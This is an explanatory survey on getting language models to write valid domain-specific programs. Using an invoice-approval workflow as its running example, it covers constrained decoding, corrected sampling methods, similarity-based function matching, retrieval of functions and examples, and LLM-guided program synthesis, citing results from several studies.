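*Adapting LLMs for Structured Natural Language API Integration* (Chan, Mirylenka and colleagues at IBM, 2024) applies the method to office automations much like the invoice workflow. The researchers' grammar listed all 21,712 calls that the workflows could make to 85 applications. They trained a small model, BLOOM-3B, on such workflows and tested it with and without constraints. On requests similar to the training data, constraints raised the share of calls that existed from 88.8% to 100%, but raised the share of workflows that exactly matched the reference only from 83.6% to 85.2%. On unfamiliar kinds of request, the share of calls that existed rose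 from 81.2% to 100%, and exact matches rose from 34.4% to 40.6%. The researchers note that a constrained model may produce a call that exists but is slightly wrong. An office would find that harder to spot than a call to a function that doesn't exist, which fails at once.

### Types and static analysis

In the invoice language, the grammar also checks types, because people and amounts have separate rules. This stops working once users can define their own names. If a workflow could begin with `approver = manager`, whether `request_approval(approver)` is valid would depend on an earlier line, and a context-free grammar can't express that dependency.

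Code editors already solve part of this problem. When a programmer types a variable name and a dot, the editor lists the functions and fields that can follow, which it finds by static analysis (examining code without running it). Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues (2023), in *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context*, turned these lists into masks. When the model writes a dot, their monitor uses the analysis to find which names fit and blocks everything else until the model has finished one of them. With six tries per task, the small model SantaCoder produced Java code that compiled for 73% of tasks, up from 60% without the monitor. Agreement with the original programmers' code rose only from 32.1% to 34.3%.

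Mündler and colleagues went further and enforced types throughout a program. They had found that 94% of the compilation errors six open models made in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. In one case a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. A syntax mask would let the model close the bracket. The type-constrained decoder searches for operations that lead from a number to a string, such as `.toString()`, and allows only continuations that lead to a string.

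Type constraints removed 75.3% and 52.1% of compilation errors on two sets of program-writing and translation tasks, while perfect syntax masks would have removed 9.0% and 4.9%. Compared with unconstrained generation, the number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations, but by 37% when the task was to fix a program that didn't compile.

Masking can add only as much as the share of outputs that would otherwise be invalid, which is why the gain on new programs was small. Most of Qwen2.5 32B's failures on these programs compiled without the constraints, so no type check could have caught them. Another 21 programs compiled only with the constraints, and 15 of these also passed their tests, so the small gain doesn't mean that the constrained programs were bad.

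Type constraints can also make a model guess. DeepSeek Coder wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor but did not specify what to return if the search found nothing. The type constraints forced it to add a line, and it wrote `return 1`, though they would have accepted any other number too.

Type constraints increased the median generation time by 39% on one set of tasks and 52% on the other. Checking the entire vocabulary at each step pushed every task past a five-minute limit. Mündler and colleagues therefore draw one token, check it, and draw again if it fails. This gives the same probabilities as masking, and in a test with the smallest model, the first draw was valid 99.4% of the time.

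### How masking distorts the odds

A mask blocks a token only if no valid ending can follow it. It doesn't account for how likely a valid ending is, so a program to which the model assigns low probability can become its usual output.

Suppose the office manager adds "and let the supplier know" to the request. A workflow in the invoice language can notify only the manager or the accountant. After the filing step, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to token A, which begins a `notify` step, and 0.1 to token B, a bracket that ends the workflow. After A, the model puts almost all the probability on `supplier`, which the language does not allow, so the chance of a valid ending is only 0.01, compared with 0.9 after B.

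Both tokens pass the mask because `notify(accountant)` is a valid step, so the software picks A in 90% of runs, and in every run at temperature zero. The mask then blocks `supplier`, and the workflow messages someone the office never meant to notify.

The true distribution over valid programs is the one we would get by letting the model write freely and discarding the invalid programs. The probability of a valid program is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 through A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 through B. A's share of the valid programs is therefore 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%. The other 91% leave the message out. Leaving it out isn't what the manager asked for either, but the language has no way to write to the supplier, and no message is probably better than one to the wrong person.

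Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, give the general rule. To follow the true distribution, software has to choose each token t in proportion to

p(t | s) · c(s followed by t)

where c is the chance that the model, writing on without a mask, would finish with a valid program. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, describe the result as a "trap": one likely token commits the model to a continuation that stays valid and is wrong.

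Masking does more damage when it removes more probability. If the model already gives nearly all its probability to valid tokens, c is close to 1 everywhere and masking changes little. TypeScript is common in training data, which may be one reason the first draw was so often valid. Masking is riskier for a company's private language, which models have rarely seen.

### Getting closer to the true distribution

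The simplest fix is rejection sampling, which lets the model write without a mask and discards invalid programs. The remaining programs follow the true distribution exactly. In the supplier example, 9.9% of programs are valid, so getting one would take about ten tries. Valid programs can be much rarer. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts in a strict format, only two out of 500 were valid.

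Grammar-aligned decoding tries to estimate c, the probability that a partial output will end up valid. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every allowed token will lead to a valid output. Each time the model reaches a dead end, ASAp lowers the estimate for the tokens that led there. The estimates eventually become exact, but this can take thousands of samples. On the test scripts, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the true distribution than samples from plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to discover each error before it can rule it out, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also records dead ends, but it samples by rejection instead of under a mask, which keeps the distribution exact.

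Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from one valid program and revises it repeatedly. At each step, the software cuts the current program w at some point and has the model write a new ending under the mask, giving a candidate w′. It accepts the candidate with probability

min{ 1, P(w′) · q(w | w′) / ( P(w) · q(w′ | w) ) }

P is the model's own probability for the whole program, without a mask, and q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ when the current program is w. In the supplier example, assume that each branch has one valid ending and that the software always restarts from the choice between A and B. When the current program uses A, the software proposes a B program in 10% of steps and always accepts it. When the current program uses B, the software proposes an A program in 90% of steps but accepts only one in 90 of them. Over time, A's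 share falls from 90% towards 9%. It is still 34% after ten steps and 17% after twenty, so the improvement takes many extra generations.

In the researchers' benchmarks, ten steps of this restarting version reduced the distance from the true distribution about fivefold compared with masking. The researchers wanted varied inputs for finding software bugs. The best version's inputs for the database program SQLite reached 33.7% of its branches, compared with 28.3% for masking.

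In sequential Monte Carlo, the model writes several drafts in parallel. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method to steer language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. After each token, the software multiplies a draft's weight by Z, the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allows. From time to time it drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. Of ten drafts in the supplier example, about nine would take A and one would take B. The nine would soon have a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.09 together, against roughly 0.9 for the tenth, so B would get its correct share of 91%. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten takes B, in which case reweighting cannot recover it. Copying also makes the drafts more alike, as Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic Control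 of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, which deals with sentence structure.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token. For example, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, ran partial programs on test cases and favoured the drafts that passed. On tasks including data-science code and SQL, their method let small open models outperform models more than eight times as large. The methods that came closest to the true distribution also gave the best answers. This matters to the invoice office because it needs one good workflow, not a varied collection.

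All of these methods need extra computation every time the model writes a program. Tuccio and colleagues do the extra computation during training instead. The model writes valid outputs under the mask, and their method rewards outputs that an unchanged copy of the model rates as likely and from which that copy could reconstruct the request. After training, the model needs only ordinary masking, and it scored 9.8 points higher on average than the same model without the training. The tasks were sign-language transcription, classification and finding names in text, so the result may not carry over to programs.

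### Checks that need a complete statement

A compiler can't check half a statement, so it can't produce a mask for the next token. *Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) therefore pauses generation whenever the model finishes a statement, a block or a function. Software then fills in whatever the code is missing and runs the compiler. If the code passes, the software saves that point as a checkpoint. If it fails, the software returns to an earlier checkpoint, gives the model the error message and resumes generation from there. If the same error recurs, the software goes back further, because the cause may be several lines above where the compiler reported it.

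Zhou and colleagues tested this on translating programs from C to Rust and from JavaScript to TypeScript. They compared it with the usual method, in which the model finishes a program, receives the errors and tries again. With the small model Qwen3-4B and the same token limit, the share of programs that passed the compiler's checks rose from 72.3% to 82.0% for Rust and from 33.3% to 46.0% for TypeScript. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, gained less, rising from 92% to 97% for Rust and from 57% to 66% for TypeScript. With the small model, the Rust translations took about a fifth less time than with the usual method, despite the extra checks, but the TypeScript ones took 85% longer because the checking tools were slow.

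Only 8.3% of the Rust translations behaved like the original program on every test, compared with 9.3% for the usual method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only check during generation was the compiler, which can't check whether a program behaves correctly. Checking behaviour during generation would require tests that can run on partial programs.

In *TreeCoder*, Princis, Sharma and David (2026) treat all of these methods as ways to search a tree of partial programs. Their software lets users combine a search method with checks on syntax, style and execution, and it can tune the combination automatically. They argue that no single search method is best for every task.

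### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

Several studies since 2024 have found that models solve problems less well when they have to write in a strict format. Most of the experiments use JSON, a text format for data with named fields. In the invoice office, a model forced to begin with `on_invoice(` might not be able to work out what the request means before it starts writing.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B solved 66.2% when it wrote freely, but 48.9% when a mask made it put both its reasoning and its answer into JSON fields. When it reasoned freely and the mask was on only for the final answer, it solved 77.9%. The mask did not harm another small model, Gemma 2 9B. It solved 82.7% when it wrote freely, 84.2% with the mask on throughout and 86.9% with the mask on only for the final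 answer.

Part of the improvement over unconstrained output came from how answers were graded. In one puzzle about dancing partners, Llama correctly concluded "Helga" without a mask, but the expected answer was the letter A. When a mask constrained the final answer, the model added the right letter.

In October 2026, most of the same researchers argued that masking had been blamed for problems caused by the prompts. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking the final answer can't lower the chance of a correct one, as long as the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the mask allows the correct answer. This is because masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Z, which is never more than 1. This result is compatible with the distortion described above. In the supplier example, masking raises the chance of getting a valid program that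 took B only slightly, from 9% to 10%, but raises the chance of getting one that took A from 0.9% to 90%.

Their experiments are consistent with the proof. In one task, which was to join the last letters of several names, the researchers kept a model's reasoning fixed and had a second model write the final answer with and without a mask. For reasoning by Qwen3.5-9B, the mask raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. When Qwen3.5-9B had to reason inside JSON, its accuracy averaged 77% and varied enormously with the prompt. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when reasoning inside JSON (78.4%) than when reasoning freely (72.4%). The format can therefore raise or lower accuracy a great deal, and the mask is not the main cause.

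The proof doesn't cover a mask on the reasoning itself. Such a mask could improve accuracy by blocking only bad reasoning, or reduce it to zero by blocking every line of reasoning that leads to the right answer. Since nobody knows in advance which effect a rule will have, it is safer to constrain only the program.

The software then needs a signal for when to switch the mask on. *Thinking Before Constraining* uses the token with which the model would normally end its text. The software intercepts that token and makes the model write the program instead. In the invoice case, the model could work out in plain words whether the office wants small invoices filed before it has to start the program with `on_invoice(`. An opening bracket would be a poor signal, because the model may use one while it is still reasoning, and the mask would cut the reasoning short.

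## How is a model's wording matched to functions and examples that exist?

Constrained decoding can prevent a model from writing the name of a function that doesn't exist, but it doesn't help the model find the right one among thousands of real functions. Similarity-based mapping helps with this by comparing texts and picking the closest known function or example. Software can do this before the model writes, to put relevant functions and worked examples into the prompt, or afterwards, to replace an invented name with a real one.

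### Where models invent functions

An API is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested how well models call the APIs of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each of their 622 tasks was Python code that stopped just before a call, after a comment describing what the call should do. GPT-4o's calls were valid 93.7% of the time for functions that appear more than 100 times in a large public collection of code, but only 38.6% of the time for functions that appear at most ten times. Of the invalid calls on tasks that needed these rare functions, 53% named a function that doesn't exist, 34% used the right function with the wrong arguments, and 13% used a different real function.

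GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have probably seen more of these functions in training, though not a company's private ones.

Recent models still invent things when the request contains a mistake. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked 17 models how to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, a software package that doesn't exist, and 16 described it as if it were real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. If an attacker had registered a package under that name, a developer who ran the command would install it.

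### Two ways to measure closeness

Edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, works well for misspellings. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), a study of models using software libraries that have changed, describes a model that used the name `genz-malek` for a rule in the mathematics library SciPy. The correct name is `genz-malik`, which differs by one letter.

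Matching by spelling works poorly when the model has used different words from the DSL. Suppose it writes `ask_manager` in the invoice workflow, where the DSL has `request_approval`. That is the correct function, but its edit distance from `ask_manager` is 14, compared with 11 for both `notify` and `file_document`.

Embeddings compare meaning instead. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

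cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each embedding model spreads its scores differently, so 0.8 from one model can indicate a different degree of similarity than 0.8 from another.

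### Replacing an invented name

Suppose an embedding model gives these scores for `ask_manager` (the numbers are invented):

| Function | Similarity to `ask_manager` |
|---|---|
| `request_approval` | 0.81 |
| `notify` | 0.78 |
| `file_document` | 0.35 |

The top match is the right one, but its lead is only 0.03. Another embedding model, or a slightly different description of `notify`, could reverse the order. The workflow would then become:

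```
on_invoice(if_amount_over(5000, notify(manager); file_document()))
```

This program passes every grammar and type check, because `notify` and `request_approval` both take a person. But `notify` doesn't wait for an answer, so the office would file invoices that the manager would have refused. The replacement also hides the error, since a call to `ask_manager` would have failed at once.

A safer rule looks at the best score s₁ and the second-best score s₂, and makes the replacement only if

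s₁ ≥ t and s₁ − s₂ ≥ m

where t is a threshold and m is a required margin. With t = 0.75 and m = 0.10, `ask_manager` passes the threshold but fails the margin. The system then asks the office whether the manager should approve the invoice or only receive a message about it. If the model had written `get_approval`, with scores of 0.93 and 0.70, the replacement would go ahead. For `pay_supplier`, the best score might be 0.45, and the system should report that the language has no such function. Without a threshold it would choose something anyway, and a request for a payment could turn into a filing step.

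Someone has to set t and m, ideally by testing them on names that a model actually invented and whose correct function is known. Stricter values lead to fewer silent mistakes but more needless questions. For invoices, a few needless questions are probably less harmful than silent mistakes.

Replacing the function names a model writes with the closest matches in the catalogue can make runs more consistent. If the model writes `get_approval` in one run and `request_signoff` in the next, and both are replaced with `request_approval`, the two workflows come out the same. This depends on a stable catalogue, because a newly added function may become the closest match for a name that used to map correctly.

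Even a high score with a wide margin shows only that two texts are about similar things. The descriptions of `approve_invoice` and `reject_invoice` might differ by a single word. Comparing names or descriptions can't establish whether two functions behave alike, because that depends on what they do for each input. A test can check this behavior. For example, when the manager refuses an invoice of 6,200 euros, the workflow must not file it, but the version with `notify` files it anyway.

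Strong models make a related mistake about functions they can see and try out. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) describes models experimenting with unfamiliar functions to work out what they do. For the three strongest models tested (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), overconfidence accounted for 43.3% of failures and invented content for only 0.7%. Models often accepted an explanation of a function that contradicted examples they had already seen.

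In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) took small models' calls to nonexistent tools and replaced the names with those of real tools. This improved accuracy by less than 3%, because the matching often failed to recover the intended tool.

Correcting an invented function name may also not be enough, because the model may already have written later steps to suit the function it invented. Jain and colleagues took real programs, replaced a function's name with an invented one, such as `fetch_item` in place of `get_item`, and had models continue the code. The continuations were less like the original programs than when the name was real. With the largest model, the similarity fell from 43.9% to 39.7%.

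The software must detect an invented name before it can replace it. In the invoice language, that takes one lookup in a list of five functions. Detection is harder in Python, where a checker may not be able to determine what kind of object a variable holds, and therefore which functions belong to it. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of the answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Static analysis detected between 14% and 85% of these features, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

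### Retrieving functions before the model writes

A model is less likely to invent the name of a function or step if the real name is in its prompt. When the catalogue of names is too large to fit in the prompt, software has to choose which entries to include. *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024) describes how the software company ServiceNow makes this choice for a product that turns requests into workflows. The product has tens of thousands of possible steps, and customers add their own.

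A small network, the retriever, computes embeddings for the request and for every step and database table. The names of the steps and tables closest to the request go into the prompt, and a language model trained on such prompts writes the workflow. Ordinary embeddings worked poorly because they compare sentences with sentences, while step names are fragments of code. Training the retriever on pairs of requests and steps raised the share of needed steps that appeared in its 15 suggestions from 42.5% to 74.3%.

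In a test of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 157 requests typed by expert users, retrieval cut the share of invented steps from 13.7% to 1.9% and the share of invented tables from 20.6% to 4.2%. The share of workflows with exactly the right trigger, which determines when the workflow starts, rose from 54.7% to 66.4%. But retrieval barely improved the model's choice of steps, whose overlap with the expected steps rose only from 0.669 to 0.672 on a scale from 0 to 1.

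Retrieval helped more on workflows from other customers. In one of these five collections, 76% of the steps never appeared in the training data. The average overlap across all five was 0.714 with retrieved suggestions and 0.629 when the same model ran without them. The share of invented tables was 6.6% with suggestions and 42.8% without.

A retriever's mistakes can be hard to see in the result. In one case, it failed to suggest the step `send_slack_message`, which posts to the messaging service Slack, and the model used `send_notification` instead. That step exists, so a check for invented names would not catch the error, but the message would not go where the user wanted it. The same problem could occur in the invoice office if a retriever suggested `notify` but not `request_approval`. Béchard and Marquez Ayala propose splitting a request into parts and searching separately for each, so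 that the retriever doesn't miss an unusual step in a long sentence.

Bad suggestions can also cause errors in calls that a model would have got right without help. In the method that Jain and colleagues tested, the model writes a call, the software uses it to search the documentation, and the model writes the call again with the results in its prompt. They set the search to find the right function only half the time. GPT-4o's rate of valid calls rose from 38.6% to 47.9% for rare functions but fell from 93.7% to 54.6% for common ones.

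One remedy is to search the documentation only when the model seems to need it. The software retrieves documentation if the model's first call names a function that isn't in the index, or if the model gave any token of the name a probability below 0.8. With this rule, GPT-4o received documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. Its calls were valid 94.2% of the time for common functions and 55.4% of the time for rare ones. Both rates were higher than with always searching or never searching.

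Valid calls also depend on what the prompt says about each function. When the search always found the right function, the small model StarCoder2-3B made valid calls in 52.7% of tasks if the prompt gave only the function's name, and in 86.8% if it also listed the required and optional arguments. The full documentation raised this only to 88.8% and took 13 times as many tokens. For the invoice workflow, a prompt should therefore show `request_approval(PERSON)` rather than just the name.

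Newer work also finds that documentation helps, but that models don't always use it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, structured documentation improved results more than a larger model or instructions to reason did. Yet in 42.1% of the cases where a model failed to adopt a changed function, it ignored the specification in its prompt.

### Choosing worked examples by their programs

Prompts often include worked examples, each a request with the program that answers it. Choosing the examples whose requests sound most like the new one can go wrong, as Poesia and colleagues show in their work on Synchromesh, which also includes a constrained decoder.

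GPT-3 had to write a query for the question "Which city has the highest number of airports?" The most similar question in the collection of examples was "Which city has the highest elevation?", whose query only looks up the elevation column in the airports table. GPT-3 imitated that example and used a column called `NumberOfAirports`, which doesn't exist. The correct query groups the airports by city, counts each group and sorts the counts. GPT-3 wrote the right query when the prompt instead included the example "Return the team with the most technicians", which is worded quite differently but also needs grouping and counting.

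The difficulty is that the software has to choose examples before it has a program for the new request, so it can't compare programs directly. Target similarity tuning trains the text-similarity model to predict how similar the programs will be from the requests alone. If u₁ and u₂ are two requests in the training data and p₁ and p₂ are their programs, training minimises the average over many pairs of

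( f(u₁, u₂) − S(p₁, p₂) )²

Here f is the similarity the text model computes between the requests, and S is the similarity between the programs' syntax trees. S is based on tree edit distance and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Two other requests can be compared with the original invoice request. One reads, "When an invoice over 5,000 euros arrives, tell the accountant." The other reads, "Bills above 8,000 need the boss's OK before they go in the archive." The first sounds closer to the original, and an untrained text model might score it 0.85 and the second 0.45. Comparing the workflow trees reverses the ranking. Turning the original workflow into the accountant's takes four edits: replacing the function, replacing the person, deleting the filing step, and deleting the node that groups the two steps. The original tree has seven nodes, so S = 1 − 4/7 = 0.43. The workflow for the boss's OK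 differs from the original only in the amount, so S = 1 − 1/7 = 0.86.

The squared differences are 0.18 and 0.17. Training reduces both by lowering the first text score and raising the second, until the request about the boss's OK becomes the preferred example.

On the calendar language SMCalFlow, the tuned selection raised the share of Codex's programs that exactly matched the reference from 45% to 63%. On SQL, the share of queries that returned the right result rose only from 56% to 60%. The untuned system was already a strong baseline because it also retrieved the five closest examples by cosine similarity. The gain on SMCalFlow was far larger than the gain from constrained decoding, probably because a good example can show the model a better plan, which matters most in a language that is rare in its training data.

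Later work makes the gain from the tuning itself look less certain. In *TST^R*, Khatry, Gupta and colleagues (2023) adapted the method for commercial use. They left a large hosted model unchanged and trained only a tiny network to transform its embeddings. They also chose the training pairs more carefully, looking for requests with similar programs and for requests that sound alike but have different programs. They replaced expensive code-generation tests with a ranking test, which measures how often the system ranks the more useful of two examples higher.

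The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for M (the language for transforming tables in Microsoft's Power Query), SMCalFlow, and the command language Bash. The SMCalFlow column shows partial similarity to the reference, so its figures aren't comparable with the exact-match figures above.

| How the examples were chosen | M | SMCalFlow | Bash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same random examples every time | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
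| Closest by a large model's embeddings | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Original target similarity tuning | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| TST^R | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Retrieving relevant examples with plain embeddings gave most of the benefit, and TST^R added about one point. The original method did worse than plain embeddings on two languages because it had fit too closely to the wording of its training requests. In the ranking test, it ranked the right example higher 90% of the time for requests from the training data but only 57% of the time for new ones, where guessing would give 50%. TST^R scored 72% and 68%, respectively. The results for new requests would apply to an office whose staff phrase requests in their own ways.

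Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024), in *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*, combined tuned example selection with function definitions in a Microsoft language for office automation. The language covers about 700 API functions and tasks such as invoice processing. They tested GPT-4 on 1,000 requests, giving it five examples for each. Compared with ordinary example selection, tuned selection reduced the share of workflows with invented function names by 3.5 percentage points. Adding the definitions of the functions used in those examples brought the reduction to 6.3 points and cut invented parameter names by 20 points. The average similarity to the correct workflow rose by only 0.02.

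Bassamzadeh and Methani also tested prompts with 20 examples in which they replaced the definitions of the functions in those examples with definitions that a search had matched to the request. Invented parameter names became 5.7 points more common. They suspect that too many descriptions can confuse the model. Another possible reason is that a definition is easier to use next to an example that uses the function.

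### Reusing steps that a person has demonstrated

An office can also build its own catalogue by demonstrating tasks. *WebRobot* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that uses a person's demonstration of a repetitive task in a web browser to synthesize a program that continues the task. The tool contains no language model and doesn't compare meanings.

One of its tasks is to collect the address and phone number of every sandwich shop near each postcode on a list. The user enters the first postcode, clicks the search button, and copies the address and phone number of the first two shops. WebRobot then proceeds as follows:

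1. It notices that the last four actions could be two rounds of a loop over the shops, and writes that loop as a guess.
2. It simulates the loop and compares the result with the recorded actions. It discards the guess unless the loop reproduces more than its first round.
3. It shows the user the next action that the loop would take, which is to copy the third shop's address.
4. The user accepts or rejects the prediction. After a few correct predictions, WebRobot takes over.

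When the user has moved to the next page twice, WebRobot wraps the loop in another one that goes through the pages. After a second postcode, it adds a third loop that goes through the whole list of postcodes. Guessing a loop from two rounds and then checking it is much easier than writing rules that recognise every possible loop in a long recording. Dong and colleagues report that WebRobot automated most of 76 real web tasks effectively.

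A loop of this kind repeats the same actions for every row, but rows in office data often need different treatment. *DiLogics* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) handles this by adding similarity-based mapping to WebRobot. In their example, a clerk enters a spreadsheet of lunch orders on a restaurant website. One order includes "a side of soup", so the clerk opens a menu and clicks the soup option. DiLogics stores these actions with the wording of the request. When a later order contains "add a daily soup", DiLogics matches it to the stored step by cosine similarity and repeats the actions. It uses similarity again to find the right option on the new page, which may have a different layout. If no stored step is close to a request, such as "select barbeque sauce", DiLogics stops and prompts the user for a demonstration, much as the invoice system would if it had a threshold.

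The user demonstrates two full rows and confirms each predicted action in the third before DiLogics runs by itself. Ten students who had never used web automation tried it on four websites, with ten rows of data for each. On average, 91.2% of the rows were entirely correct, and 29 of the 40 runs had no errors. A run took about eight minutes. Accuracy was 100% on Amazon but 82% on Ticketmaster, where results varied widely between participants.

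These figures come from a small study without a comparison system. Participants could ask the experimenter for help, and they often needed more than one attempt. Nine of the ten participants also improved the matching by rewording steps themselves, for instance from "lactose intolerant" to "remove dairy products". Some noticed a mistake but could not pause the program before it moved to another page.

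DiLogics also shows that a good match in meaning can still produce the wrong behaviour. For "remove dairy products", it might tick "no cheese" and treat the request as done, although the page also has a "no milk" option. This can happen because the stored actions ticked one box and DiLogics doesn't check whether that was enough.

### Changing the names instead

Designers can rename the functions instead of correcting a model's wording. In *SheetCopilot*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) did this for a system that operates spreadsheets. They suspected that the model confused their functions with similarly named ones from its training, and so invented functions or added arguments that theirs didn't accept. They therefore chose synonyms whose embeddings were far from those of the official names. For example, `Write` became `RangeInputValue`, and `SetConditionalFormat` became `FormatWithRules`.

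Using GPT-3.5, the system correctly completed 45.2% of 221 tasks with unfamiliar names and 44.3% without them, a difference of two tasks, while slightly fewer of its plans ran without an error. The model could therefore work with unfamiliar names, but the difference is too small to show that they are better. Documentation had a much larger effect. The system completed 18.1% of the tasks without documentation, 28.1% with descriptions of the functions, and 44.3% with both descriptions and usage examples.

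Lee and colleagues instead renamed tools to match what a model would expect. They had the model propose a name 32 times from each tool's description, and software selected the proposal with the most others within a small edit distance. For Llama 3.1 8B, calls to plausible but nonexistent tools fell by 80%. On another test, the share of correct tool choices rose from 58.1% to 68.6%. Larger models usually gained less because they already made fewer such calls.

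Giving a function the name the model expects should help when the function does what that name suggests and takes the usual arguments. An unfamiliar name could prevent a mistake when, for example, a spreadsheet function called `Write` takes different arguments from the `Write` in the model's training data. In either case, each new name belongs to exactly one function, so the system doesn't need a similarity score to decide which function to run.

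## How do a language model and a symbolic search build a program together?

Grammars and catalogues can ensure that every function in a workflow exists and takes the right kind of argument, but the functions still have to work together to do what the office wants. A symbolic search alone can take too long to find the right combination, and a language model tends to pick relevant functions but combine some of them wrongly. Several systems therefore use the model to suggest programs and the search to correct them.

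### Building small programs first

Bottom-up enumeration starts with the smallest pieces of a language and combines them into larger ones. Suppose the specification is the same two examples as before: an invoice of 6,200 euros goes to the manager and then to the archive, and nothing happens to one of 4,000. If size means the number of nodes in the syntax tree, the search in the invoice language begins like this:

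- size 1: `manager`, `accountant`, `file_document()` and amounts such as `5000`
- size 2: `request_approval(manager)`, `notify(accountant)` and the other two steps that name a person
- size 3: conditions such as `if_amount_over(5000, file_document())` and the sequence `file_document(); file_document()`
- size 4: longer combinations such as `request_approval(manager); file_document()`

The complete workflow has seven nodes, so the search reaches it at size 7. The search stores every piece it builds, so once it has `request_approval(manager); file_document()`, it can put a condition around the two steps without building them again.

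The search also runs each new piece on the example invoices and discards it if an earlier piece gave the same results. For instance, `if_amount_over(5000, file_document())` and `if_amount_over(6000, file_document())` both file the invoice of 6,200 euros and ignore the one of 4,000. The search keeps whichever it built first, so it doesn't have to build two versions of every larger program that uses the piece. But the two pieces are equivalent only on these examples, and the search may have discarded the limit that the office wanted. Another example, such as an invoice of 5,500 euros, would distinguish them.

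The number of programs still grows exponentially with size. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In this puzzle, each grey shape takes the colour of the single-pixel shape next to it. The search had to go through every program up to size 16, about 450,000 in total, which took 4.5 minutes.

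### Using the model's drafts to set the order

Barke and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten programs to solve this puzzle, and all ten were wrong. But nearly all of them used the right functions for recolouring shapes and finding neighbours, and none used irrelevant functions such as `move` or `rotate`. Their system, HYSYNTH, therefore first tries programs made of the functions in the drafts.

It counts how often each grammar rule occurs in the drafts and turns the counts into probabilities:

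p(R) = (count(R) + α) / (N + α · k)

Here k is the number of rules that could fill the same position as R, and N is the total count for those k rules. The constant α, usually 1, ensures that a rule missing from all the drafts still has some probability. Each rule then gets a cost, rounded up to a whole number:

cost(R) = −log₂ p(R)

A rule with a probability of 1/2 has a weight of 1, and a rule with a probability of 1/8 has a weight of 3. A program's weight is the sum of the weights of its rules, and the search builds programs in order of increasing weight instead of size. Adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search reaches the most likely programs first, except where rounding the weights changes the order.

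Suppose the office now wants two approvals: "When an invoice over 5,000 euros arrives, ask the manager and the accountant to approve it, then file it." The model writes four drafts. Three of them ask both people and file the invoice but leave out the limit. The fourth has the limit but leaves out the accountant. With α = 1, the four kinds of step get these costs:

| Step | Times in the drafts | Probability | Cost |
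|---|---|---|---|
| `request_approval` | 7 | 8/16 | 1 |
| `file_document` | 4 | 5/16 | 2 |
| `if_amount_over` | 1 | 2/16 | 3 |
| `notify` | 0 | 1/16 | 4 |

The correct workflow contains one condition, two approvals and one filing step, so its cost is 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7. If we ignore the choice of people and amounts, 121 arrangements of steps have a cost of 7 or less. Without the drafts, each kind of step would have a probability of 1/4 and a cost of 2, so the correct workflow would have a cost of 8. There are 372 arrangements with a cost of 8 or less, so the four wrong drafts cut the search to about a third of that size.

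The search uses a table of costs, which works for any piece in any position. Asking the model about every piece would take hundreds of thousands of calls. The model would also need all the text that comes before a piece, which a bottom-up search can't provide because it builds each piece before deciding where it will go.

On the ARC puzzle, the guidance cut the search from 450,000 programs to 220,000 and the time to one minute. Barke and colleagues tested HYSYNTH on 299 tasks, with a limit of ten minutes each: 160 ARC puzzles, 70 text transformations like those in spreadsheets, and 69 tasks with tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions). With 100 drafts per task from GPT-4o, HYSYNTH solved 58%. The same search without guidance solved 40%, and the drafts alone solved 6%. HYSYNTH also beat a specialised synthesizer in each of the three domains.

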